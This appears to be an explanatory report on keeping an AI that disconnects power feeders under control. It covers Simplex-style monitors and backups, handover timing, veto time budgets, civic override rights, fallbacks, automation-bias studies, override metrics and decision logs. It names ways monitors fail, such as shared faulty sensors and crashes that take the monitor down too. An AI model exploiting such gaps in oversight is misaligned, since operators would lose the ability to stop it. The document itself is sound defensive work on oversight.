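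Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without understanding the AI, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat that work when the AI changes. This would help an operator whose supplier updates the model every few months. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary.

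Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching, in which the backup takes over completely, from shielding, in which software blocks or modifies a single action and leaves the AI in control. The guard that stops the storm-response AI from disconnecting a third district is a shield. An operator can use both, shielding against an isolated bad command and switching when the AI's assumptions no longer hold.

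The approach has worked in service on an aircraft whose main controller was a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called three times by radio, but the student could not respond. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue does not establish how often the system succeeds, but in this emergency warning the pilot was useless.

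### The condition for handing over in time

A system can be within its limit and already beyond saving. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. If the car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a constant rate *a* after a delay *t*, and is a distance *d* from the wall, it is safe only if

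*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 10 metres, so the monitor has to hand over while the car is at least 35 metres from the wall.

The same reasoning works for the transformer. Let *x* be the present load, *r* the fastest rate at which it can rise, and *L* the limit. The handover is early enough if

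*x* + *r* × (time between checks + time to switch + time for the backup to stop the rise) ≤ *L*

Suppose the load can rise by 5 kW per second, the monitor checks every 2 seconds, switching takes 3 seconds, and the backup needs 15 seconds to stop the rise. The load could then grow by 5 × 20 = 100 kW before the backup stopped it, so the handover has to happen at 900 kW or below to stay within a limit of 1,000 kW. If a slow mobile link increased the backup's time to 60 seconds, the load could grow by 325 kW and the threshold would fall to 675 kW, reducing the AI's working range by a quarter.

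A cautious calculation of the backup's safe region restricts the main controller, just as a slow backup does. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex gives the main controller only as much freedom as the backup's certified safe region allows. They propose using several backups and having the software construct a safe region for the current context, and report that this design kept mobile robots safe when they injected faults.

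Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's response during operation. Advance calculation leaves less to compute at run time, but it is very difficult for complex systems and often produces a region smaller than necessary. Simulation adapts better to changing conditions, but its forecasts become less accurate over longer periods.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further by replacing the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between groups of F-16s, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. A utility might like this option because it could keep a backup that nobody has formally verified.

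These calculations depend on a model of the equipment. If the power returns after a long outage and every heater on the transformer starts at once, the load may rise much faster than 5 kW per second. A threshold of 900 kW would then be too high, even if the monitor and the backup worked as designed.

### False alarms and shared faults

A monitor that checks every two seconds makes 43,200 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 raised a false alarm (an invented rate), the backup would take over about four times a day for no reason. Batteries would charge slowly each time, and staff would soon want to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. A false alarm rate of 0.01% sounds harmless, so an operator should instead state the acceptable number of false alarms per day.

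Control can also switch back and forth between the AI and the backup. If the AI resumes as soon as the load drops to 899 kW, it may push the load back over 900 kW within seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this return "unlatched". In a latched design, the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as five minutes below 850 kW. This is probably better for the batteries, but an unnecessary handover would then cause at least five minutes of slow charging.

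*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate layer of software that checks a robot's actions, interrupts them, and lets a person take over. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task, the share of cases in which unsafe action continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. Varying the sensitivity of detection showed a trade-off between detecting problems and letting work continue, since reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems.

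A monitor is also of little use if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI. If the transformer's load sensor sticks at 700 kW, the AI keeps adding load while the monitor keeps calculating that the load is safely below 900 kW. Zheng and colleagues warn that software can reason correctly from a wrong description of the world.

A monitor that shares a sensor with the AI can miss many more of the AI's errors. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of dangerous errors when its readings are correct, but 30% of those errors come from the shared sensor (both figures are invented). It would miss all of that 30% and 1% of the other 70%, for a total of 30.7%. Improving the monitor's software from 99% to 99.9% would only reduce the total to 30.07%, whereas adding a second sensor could reduce it much further. The monitor should also compare readings with each other and treat missing or frozen data as a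 reason to hand over.

The monitor and the backup can also fail along with the software or hardware they run on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor or the backup, that protection is lost. The example operator should run the monitor and the backup on a separate computer with its own power supply, and set the batteries to slow down automatically if they stop receiving a regular signal.

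### A time budget for a veto

Simplex does not suit feeder disconnections, because no simple measurement shows that the AI has picked the wrong feeder. An engineer has to do the monitor's job instead, and the same condition applies: the engineer must notice the error, understand it and act before the breaker opens.

Suppose the example operator chose supervised action and gave staff 120 seconds to veto each disconnection. The table compares a typical case with a slow one, using invented times.

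| Step | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the announcement | 20 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Understand what is wrong with it | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Find the control and stop the command | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total | 60 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time left out of 120 seconds | 60 seconds | None, 25 seconds too late |

Test results that included only the typical time would suggest that staff had twice as long as they needed. In the slow case, the district loses power 25 seconds before the engineer can stop it. Slow cases also matter most, because engineers tend to be slow for the same reasons the AI's data is poor: a bad storm, many alarms and contradictory reports.

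If the system acted only on approval, the same engineer would take 145 seconds to decide and still have 455 of the 600 seconds left to phone or send the command. Extending the veto period to 180 seconds would also cover the slow case, with 35 seconds to spare, but it would not help if the engineer was away from the screen. Requiring approval is also risky, because a live line stays on the ground if nobody approves a correct disconnection. An unanswered request should therefore sound an alarm and go to a second engineer well before the limit.

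The budget also has to cover several requests arriving at once. If one engineer notices a batch after 70 seconds and then spends 75 seconds on each request, *n* requests take 70 + 75*n* seconds. The seventh decision comes at 595 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds to open the breaker. Six is a more realistic maximum because it leaves 80 seconds for the command to travel. If more than six disconnections could arrive together, the operator needs another engineer or a rule for which request to handle first.

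Better equipment can shorten each step. A distinctive sound helps engineers notice a request, and field reports beside the request help them understand it. The engineers must still be able to recognise a wrong recommendation, which depends on training and experience.

### Overrides from outside the control room

Some harms build up over months, and the people who suffer them don't work for the operator. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, observes that existing laws and standards do not fully specify who outside an organisation may interrupt its automated systems, on what evidence, or what counts as a safe state in a particular field. The paper proposes three levels of override:

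- Level 1: a duty engineer may stop the system for up to 4 hours if there is an immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity.
- Level 2: a designated city official may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed thresholds.
- Level 3: a civic board that includes community representatives may stop it for up to 30 days if the effects are material, persistent or systemic. This requires a plan to reduce the harm and a public notice.

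Any resident may request an override. The decision to override must cite a measure that has crossed its threshold. However, an engineer may act at Level 1 before all the evidence is in if immediate harm is plausible. At every level, the system may switch only to a fallback that its operators have already validated. Each override produces a log and a report.

The fairness measure divides the harm to one group, relative to that group's normal use, by the same figure for everyone else. If a power shortage left one group 6% short of the electricity it needed and everyone else 4% short, the ratio would be 1.5. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as an illustrative threshold and leaves the real value to local deliberation. Other suggested triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours (a little under one a year) and 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day.

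Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations.

| Simulation | Without the override | With the override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage lasting a day | Protected customers lost 5.61 times as much of their demand as others | 0.69 times as much | Other customers' unserved energy rose from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours |
| Heating in a community centre on a cold evening | Older visitors had 2 hours of discomfort | None | 77 kilowatt-hours more energy, or 1.1% |
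| Traffic signals on a 4 × 4 street grid | Pedestrians waited a median of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | Mean vehicle delay rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds |

Bus services also became more regular in the traffic simulation. In the power simulation, the protected customers had medical or accessibility needs, so many people would accept the result. But the override moved the shortage to the other customers, whose energy shortfall more than doubled. Mushkani held the total shortage constant to isolate this effect, so the simulation cannot show whether a fairer fallback would cause larger power cuts overall.

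The size of the improvement also depends on the original power controller, which left a lot to correct because it minimised a weighted cost that put protected customers at a disadvantage. All the data were synthetic, and each simulation gave a single fixed result with no margin of error. Community organisations and city staff helped choose the measures, but they supplied no operating records and did not endorse the thresholds. Mushkani says a real system would need calibration and protection against strategic overrides. The results are good grounds for a trial, and the rules about validated fallbacks and expiry times are useful even without one.

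The example operator could not wait for a civic board to consider a ten-minute disconnection, but a board could examine whether the AI cuts off some districts more often than others. It would have to be careful with small numbers. If a group made up 20% of customers and the AI treated everyone alike, chance alone would still give the group 24 or more of the 100 (invented) yearly disconnections in nearly one year in five, enough to push the ratio above 1.2. The ratio could also be high because districts with more overhead lines have more fallen lines. A high ratio therefore justifies an investigation, but not automatically stopping the AI in the middle of winter.

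### Hawaii's false missile alert

An organisation can prepare an action thoroughly without preparing to reverse it. Hawaii's emergency management agency did this in January 2018, in an incident that involved no AI. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator.

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January, a supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the words "this is not a drill". One officer, who later wrote that they had believed the threat was real, selected the template for a live alert and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. At 8:07, an alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile went out to phones, televisions and radios across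 the state.

| Time | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 8:12 | Cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission |
| 8:20 | Posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat |
| 8:27 | Met to discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | Reached the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert platform, for advice |
| 8:31 | Began to create the correction |
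| 8:45 | Sent the correction to phones, televisions and radios |

Cancelling the warning took five minutes, but that did not remove it from phones or tell people it was false. It took 38 minutes to correct it. An agency that measured its override by the time taken to cancel would have recorded a decent result while residents were still looking for shelter.

Hawaii's emergency management agency had spent months refining the checklist for its missile alert drill, but the checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert, according to McGinnis's testimony for the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018). McGinnis also testified that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The FCC's final report also blamed human error and inadequate safeguards (NPSTC, *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*).

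Uncertainty about the right procedure added to the delay. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the agency could have sent the correction without FEMA's approval. Officials said they knew this but wanted advice on which type of message to send because the original alert had been so serious. A template would have settled that in advance, and the agency has since created one.

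Some alert software could not cancel a message. DHS OIG reports that the city of Monterey Park, California, accidentally sent a live message instead of a test and had no cancel function to stop it. FEMA had recommended that suppliers include one but had not required it. A buyer of control-room software should require a cancel function in the contract and test it before paying.

Hawaii's agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. An operator that copies this rule should decide whether it covers corrections, because an officer working alone might otherwise be unable to send one. The example operator could let one person tell customers that a disconnection was a mistake, but still require the crew's confirmation before reconnecting the feeder.

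The operator could write down the full procedure for reversing a disconnection before the storm season. If the AI disconnected feeder 27 by mistake, staff would stop any remaining commands, send help to homes with medical equipment, confirm that the line was clear, reconnect it and inform customers. In an exercise, the operator should time the procedure from when the breaker opens until the last home has power again.

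### A fallback with enough capacity

Once the AI is off, someone or something else has to choose the feeders. The example operator could return to the previous version of the software, use a simple rule that ranks feeders by field reports and lost voltage, or have engineers decide by hand. The previous version helps if the fault came with an update, but not if the network diagram is wrong. The simple rule avoids errors in the AI model, but it still needs working sensors. Engineers with radios and printed diagrams can work without the model or the sensors, though more slowly.

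The operator should check that a fallback does not depend on whatever has failed. If the printed diagrams come from the AI's database, they contain the same errors. If the older version runs in the supplier's data centre, a broken connection stops both versions.

The fallback also has to be fast enough. Suppose a severe storm produces 12 disconnection decisions in an hour, and an engineer without the AI needs 8 minutes for each (both figures are invented). That is 96 minutes of work, too much for one engineer. Two engineers have enough time overall, but they can still miss the 10-minute limit on a decision when several reports arrive together. If three arrive at once, the third waits 8 minutes for a free engineer, so that decision takes 16 minutes.

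The operator therefore needs a third engineer on call, a faster manual method, or a rule that lets staff disconnect a line first and investigate afterwards when a caller reports it lying on a road. Without one of these, engineers may hesitate to switch off a faulty AI because they know they cannot keep up manually. The choice also affects how many storms the operator can handle at reduced capacity while the supplier looks for the fault, which may take weeks.

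Returning to the AI is also risky, because engineers may have opened and closed dozens of breakers while it was off, and its data may still describe the network as it was before. Staff should compare every breaker position with the AI's data, limit the AI to giving advice for a while, and restore action on approval once its recommendations agree with what the crews find. It is better to wait until after the storm to do this, even if the engineers are tired and the AI seems to be working again.

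## Preparing people to override the system

An override protects the public only if the person who can use it notices a wrong recommendation and is willing to reject it. An accurate AI makes this harder, because the example operator's engineers will be right to accept almost everything it recommends.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An engineer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by missing a fallen line because the AI did not report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation, and finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their decisions, so a result from one workplace is weak evidence about another. People also make the opposite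 mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### Experiments with dispatchers, cadets and social workers

There is little direct evidence from control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say AI decision support is still in its infancy in transmission operators' control rooms. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, describes how they work with imperfect tools but does not measure their error rates. Ambulance dispatch is probably the closest comparison, but *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, found only one prospective randomised trial among five studies of dispatch support.

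*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free and several low-priority patients were waiting. In a random half of these cases, the dispatcher saw which patient the AI rated as most at risk. In the rest, the dispatcher decided without the AI. A decision counted as correct if no other waiting patient turned out to have worse vital signs.

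Across 1,245 cases, dispatchers with the AI were correct 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those without it and 55.7% expected from choosing at random. The improvement is barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can make it insignificant.

The dispatchers followed the AI in 80.9% of the AI group's 660 cases and rejected its choice in about 126. If they had always followed it, they would have been correct in 72.2% of cases, which is roughly 26 more correct decisions than they made. They followed it almost equally often whether its confidence marker was high or low, although its choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. An earlier trial of an AI that alerts dispatchers to cardiac arrests found no benefit, which its researchers also blamed on staff not following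 the alerts.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

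In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include many trials in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart, so the comparison cannot establish that training was the cause.

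Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure appears to include cases where the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject, so it probably overstates algorithm aversion.

Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the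 time, so the size of the drop may be different in real work.

Two studies of child protection staff had more encouraging results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the most serious ones. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged report uninvestigated. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, which distorted some scores.

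The workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake, so they overrode some mistaken flags but went along with more than half. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The study compares the workers' decisions with the score the tool should have given, which is itself only a prediction.

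*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers could see the risk score for some households but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in households with a visible score. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, although the trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

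The Swedish and Colorado results may differ because the Colorado staff had more information that their software lacked. The Colorado tool summarised a family's history, but the staff also knew about the new allegation. The Swedish AI already used the notes that staff typed during the call, so the dispatchers had less to add. If so, the example operator's engineers are most likely to improve on the AI when they have information it lacks, such as what a crew has just told them by phone.

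### The dispute over human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let suppliers and agencies pass the blame to junior staff. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

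In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, an article for crisis managers, Santoro argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard, and that trust should rest on how people design and test the system. Santoro accepts that responders notice things a crude system misses, such as how a suspicious van is being driven, but argues that developers can build such a cue into the model if it is systematic enough to guide people.

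Many crisis officials want people to stay in charge of decisions. At a panel reported in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), the director of the United Arab Emirates' national operations centre said that teams facing missiles and drones often had 90 seconds to act, and that people made the decision. In another example, operators delayed an interception because civilians were below. Ukraine's ambassador added that responsibility for a wrong decision lies with "the person who presses the button". These accounts help explain the officials' view, but they do not show how often the people were right.

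The experiments support a weaker version of Green's first claim. People often fail to catch errors, as the radiologists did, but the child protection studies show that people can catch them when they have independent information and time to use it. Even this weaker claim is a good reason to demand evidence that oversight works before relying on it. None of the experiments tested Green's second claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare the systems that agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule.

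The Swedish trial supports Santoro's argument about context, because the dispatchers' rejections made the results worse on balance. But that argument has limits in cases like Colorado, where the developers could not use the text of a new allegation, however informative, because it never reached the state's servers. A control room's system will also lack some information, such as a crew's phone call that nobody has entered yet.

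It seems unfair to hold an engineer responsible for an error the engineer could not have detected or stopped, although no experiment can settle who ought to answer for a decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. At the example operator, the head of network operations authorised the AI and should share responsibility for errors the engineers could not reasonably catch. The assurance case should also provide evidence that engineers will notice errors, rather than assume it.

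### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Suppose that 20 of the example operator's 2,000 yearly recommendations are wrong, and that engineers reject half of the wrong ones and 2% of the 1,980 right ones (all figures are invented). They would override about 50 recommendations a year, only 10 of them correctly, and accept the other 10 wrong ones. Two other teams could have the same override rate with very different results.

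| Team | Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | Right recommendations rejected, out of 1,980 | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 2.5% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 2.5% |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.5% |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not distinguish team B, which catches every error, from team C, which catches none. The rate also depends on the AI. If the supplier halved the AI's errors and team A behaved as before, the team would make about 45 overrides, and the share that were warranted would fall from 20% to 11% even though the engineers were no worse at their job. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because it may mean that the AI or the staff have changed.

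The operator should instead measure:

- the share of wrong recommendations that staff reject (50% for team A);
- the share of right recommendations that staff reject (2%);
- how many of the problems that the AI failed to report staff found themselves;
- how long each decision took, and what happened after it.

The operator can then ask whether overriding does more good than harm. Team A corrects 10 errors and rejects 40 good recommendations, so its overrides reduce harm overall only if following a wrong recommendation does, on average, more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is doubtful for visits to minor faults. Both mistakes can kill when the decision is about a disconnection, so a team that rejects more recommended disconnections is not necessarily safer.

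Measuring these shares takes work, because the operator has to find the errors that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. A random check of 200 of team A's 1,950 accepted recommendations would find only about one of the 10 errors. The operator would do better to check all 100 disconnections against the crews' reports and sample the rest.

Even a complete count would leave the engineers' catch rate very uncertain. If they caught 10 errors out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from 27% to 73%. At an error rate of 1%, there would be one wrong disconnection a year, too few to estimate the rate. The operator therefore needs simulated cases with planted errors. With 100 such cases and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, provided that the cases were independent.

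Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. If some of the example operator's engineers did unusually well in simulation, trainers could find out what evidence those engineers looked at.

### Training, drills and working conditions

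*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the right intentions. An override provides only the first, and the other three depend largely on how the operator trains its staff and organises their work.

The time allowed for a veto limits how many requests an engineer can answer, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an engineer who keeps up may be approving requests without reading them. In the Swedish trial, the median time from selecting the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 with the AI. Patients benefit from a faster decision, but the dispatchers may also have discussed the cases less.

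Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure may increase over-reliance. None of the trials described here tested a workload limit, so the example operator would have to find its own. It could run simulated storms with two, four and six requests at once and set the limit below the point where engineers start to miss more planted errors.

The screen could first show the field reports and voltage readings, and reveal the AI's choice only after the engineer has chosen a feeder. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised test of this order with trainee teachers, not in a control room. Those who made their own judgment first were less likely to follow misleading advice. However, people may also cling to their first answer when the AI is right, so the operator should check whether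 this order leads engineers to reject more good recommendations.

Staff also need the original evidence, not just an AI summary of it. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, described a social worker whose AI summary of an assessment was completely different from the original. She caught the mistake only because she read the original assessment.

Engineers need planted errors in their training because they cannot learn to recognise errors from live work alone. If ten engineers (an invented number) share the work, each will see about two wrong recommendations a year, and a wrong disconnection about once in ten years. In the mammogram study, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, which suggests that a demonstration in which the AI is always right is a bad way to introduce it.

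The Colorado teams trained on examples in which the score should not decide the case, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. Their results were good, but the trial did not test the training separately. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them confidence scores.

Trainers should plant errors only in a simulator, because an engineer might act on one during a live storm. They should mix the errors with many correct recommendations, because staff who expect an error every few minutes may learn to reject everything. Staff will also be more alert in training than on an ordinary night, so they probably catch a larger share of errors in the simulator than they would on shift.

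**Exercises with the AI switched off.** Engineers who seldom choose a feeder themselves may become slower or less accurate at it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people can let a fluent recommendation replace their own search and analysis, which would leave them with less practice at both. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who start after a tool arrives can correct it as well as those who learned the job without it. The example operator could have new engineers manage several simulated storms by hand before they use the AI.

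An exercise should measure accuracy as well as speed, because people can go on making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Earlier experiments had found this effect, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a warning about AI error reduces it. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about some of them, and then without it. Nobody appears to have established how often control-room staff need such exercises.

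The operator should use the exercise results to update the staffing plan. The fallback described earlier assumed 12 disconnection decisions in an hour at 8 minutes each, which two engineers could just about handle. If an exercise showed that each decision now took 12 minutes, the operator would need at least three engineers to cover the 144 minutes of work. All these figures are invented.

**Protection for staff who override in good faith.** Four out of five of team A's overrides are unwarranted. If managers marked engineers down for these, the engineers would soon learn to accept everything, and the 10 warranted overrides would disappear too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding should not harm staff careers, particularly where managers judge staff by throughput. The experiments have not tested this advice.

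The operator can protect engineers who override the system and still ask them to explain their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to account for decisions reduced automation bias. The operator could ask for a short reason after every override, and judge the override by what the engineer knew at the time rather than by how the storm turned out. It should also review, by the same standard, cases where staff accepted a wrong recommendation. Otherwise, accepting will always be safer for an engineer's career than overriding.

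The air traffic controllers studied in *Trustworthy AI* kept their work safe because they knew where their tools were unreliable and how to work around them. They learned this through daily use and from colleagues on the same shift. This evidence is qualitative and does not show which shift handover procedure works best.

At the example operator, the outgoing engineer should tell the incoming engineer which AI functions are paused, which recommendations the shift rejected and why, and where the network diagram is known to be wrong. The incoming engineer should recheck any request still waiting for approval, because they cannot know how carefully a tired colleague looked at it.

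## Recording decisions and reconstructing them afterwards

After an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, an investigator will want to know what staff knew at the time, what the AI recommended, who had authority to act on it, what the engineer saw and did, and what followed. The answers can be hard to find. The Manchester Arena Inquiry, which examined the emergency response to a bombing in May 2017, heard 267 witnesses and reported on the response more than five years after the attack, partly because it had to wait for a criminal trial.

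The police lost track of a basic fact about their response that night, although no AI was involved. Their duty officer had declared Operation Plato, the plan for a marauding terrorist attack, without telling the other emergency services. More than nine months later, the chief constable wrote to an independent reviewer that the force could prove it had told the other services. The force corrected the claim on the next working day.

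### The fields of a decision record

The table fills in a decision record for the example operator, this time for a disconnection that went wrong (all details are invented).

| Question | Fields | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff know? | Inputs and their age | Call at 02:06 about a line across a road; low voltage on feeders 27 and 31; 93% of line sensors reporting; network diagram updated 31 hours earlier |
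| What did the AI recommend? | Version and output | Version 4.2: disconnect feeder 27; second choice, feeder 31 |
| Who had authority? | Token and approver | Hourly token issued at 02:00; single-use approval by the senior engineer on shift, under her own login |
| What did the engineer see and do? | Screen, action, reason, rejected options | Saw the map, the call and both voltages; approved at 02:14; "line in road, voltage low on 27"; decided against waiting 25 minutes for a crew |
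| What followed? | Command, equipment response, outcome | Breaker open at 02:14; crew found the line on feeder 31 at 02:41; feeder 31 off at 02:42; feeder 27 back on at 03:05 |

A district lost power unnecessarily, and the fallen line stayed live for another 28 minutes. The record also points to an outdated network diagram as the likely cause. The diagram was 31 hours old, and the operator's assurance case covers the AI only if staff have updated the diagram within the past 24 hours. The AI was working outside its approved conditions, and neither the gateway nor the engineer detected this. If the record had omitted the diagram's age, the investigator might have blamed the model or the engineer.

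Ordinary software logs are often weakest at showing who authorised an action. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture for AI agents, point out that a log can contain every call an agent made without showing whose delegated authority it acted under. Storing the agent's authorisation token with the record solves this. They would also want the record to show which documents and stored memories influenced a decision, and how up to date these were.

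What the engineer saw is also hard to record. Software can store an image of the screen, but the engineer may have looked only at the map. The time between opening a request and approving it is a useful clue, because an engineer who approves a request within two seconds cannot have read the field report.

The operator also needs records of recommendations that staff rejected or never answered. Lines the AI missed are harder to document, because if it never recommends a disconnection, there is no decision to record. During storms, the operator could save the AI's inputs and its ranking of all feeders once a minute. An investigator could then find out whether the AI had the data and failed to flag the line, or never received the data.

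### What emergency services write down

Emergency services traditionally keep decision logs that record the reasons for a decision and the options that people rejected, which software logs usually leave out. British police, fire and ambulance services share a set of principles called JESIP. JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016) provides a template for commanders to record what they knew, what could go wrong, which policies they considered, what options they had, why they chose one and how the decision later turned out. The template has separate spaces for the decision-makers and the person who recorded the decision.

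Under JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022), commanders must make each entry in the decision log at the first reasonable opportunity and explain any delay of more than a few minutes. They must cross out a mistake with a single line and initial it, so the original stays readable, and draw a line through blank space so that nobody can fill it in later. Software can also keep the original readable by adding a correction as a new entry that refers to the old one.

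A commander who is busy with an emergency can't easily write all this down. In a course booklet for health commanders, NHS England therefore requires health organisations to have trained loggists, who keep the log while someone else makes the decisions. Loggists should work for at most three hours at a time, or less if the incident is intense, so an eight-hour storm would need at least two taking turns.

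The American equivalent, the ICS 214 activity log, is simpler. According to FEMA's *ICS-214*, every supervisor must keep one, note significant activities and events, and give the original to a documentation unit. A hospital version from the California Hospital Association (2024) also covers decisions made. For feeder 27, such a form would probably record the time of the disconnection, while a JESIP log would also record why the engineer did not wait for the crew.

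Handwritten logs can be wrong, however. At Manchester, some notes of important telephone calls were inaccurate, and investigators discovered this only because the calls had been recorded. The inquiry's chairman concluded that inaccurate notes can be worse than none, because people assume they are right. Two police officers had also carried voice recorders, and the chairman counted those recordings among the most important evidence. He also used them to help judge how busy and stressed the officers were.

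Recordings miss reasons that people don't say aloud. Senior fire officers held many conversations by mobile phone and later disagreed about what they had said. One police inspector whose decisions the inquiry had to examine closely gave his first witness statement two and a half years after the attack. The inquiry recommends completing decision logs within 24 hours unless there is a compelling reason for delay, but the ambulance service had allowed 72 hours.

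The example operator can have software record times, versions and inputs, which it does better than people, and have the engineer say the reason and the rejected option aloud as she approves the command. Saying "Line in the road, voltage low on 27, crew too far away" takes a few seconds. A loggist can write it up afterwards, and the operator keeps the audio in case the loggist misheard.

### Making later changes visible

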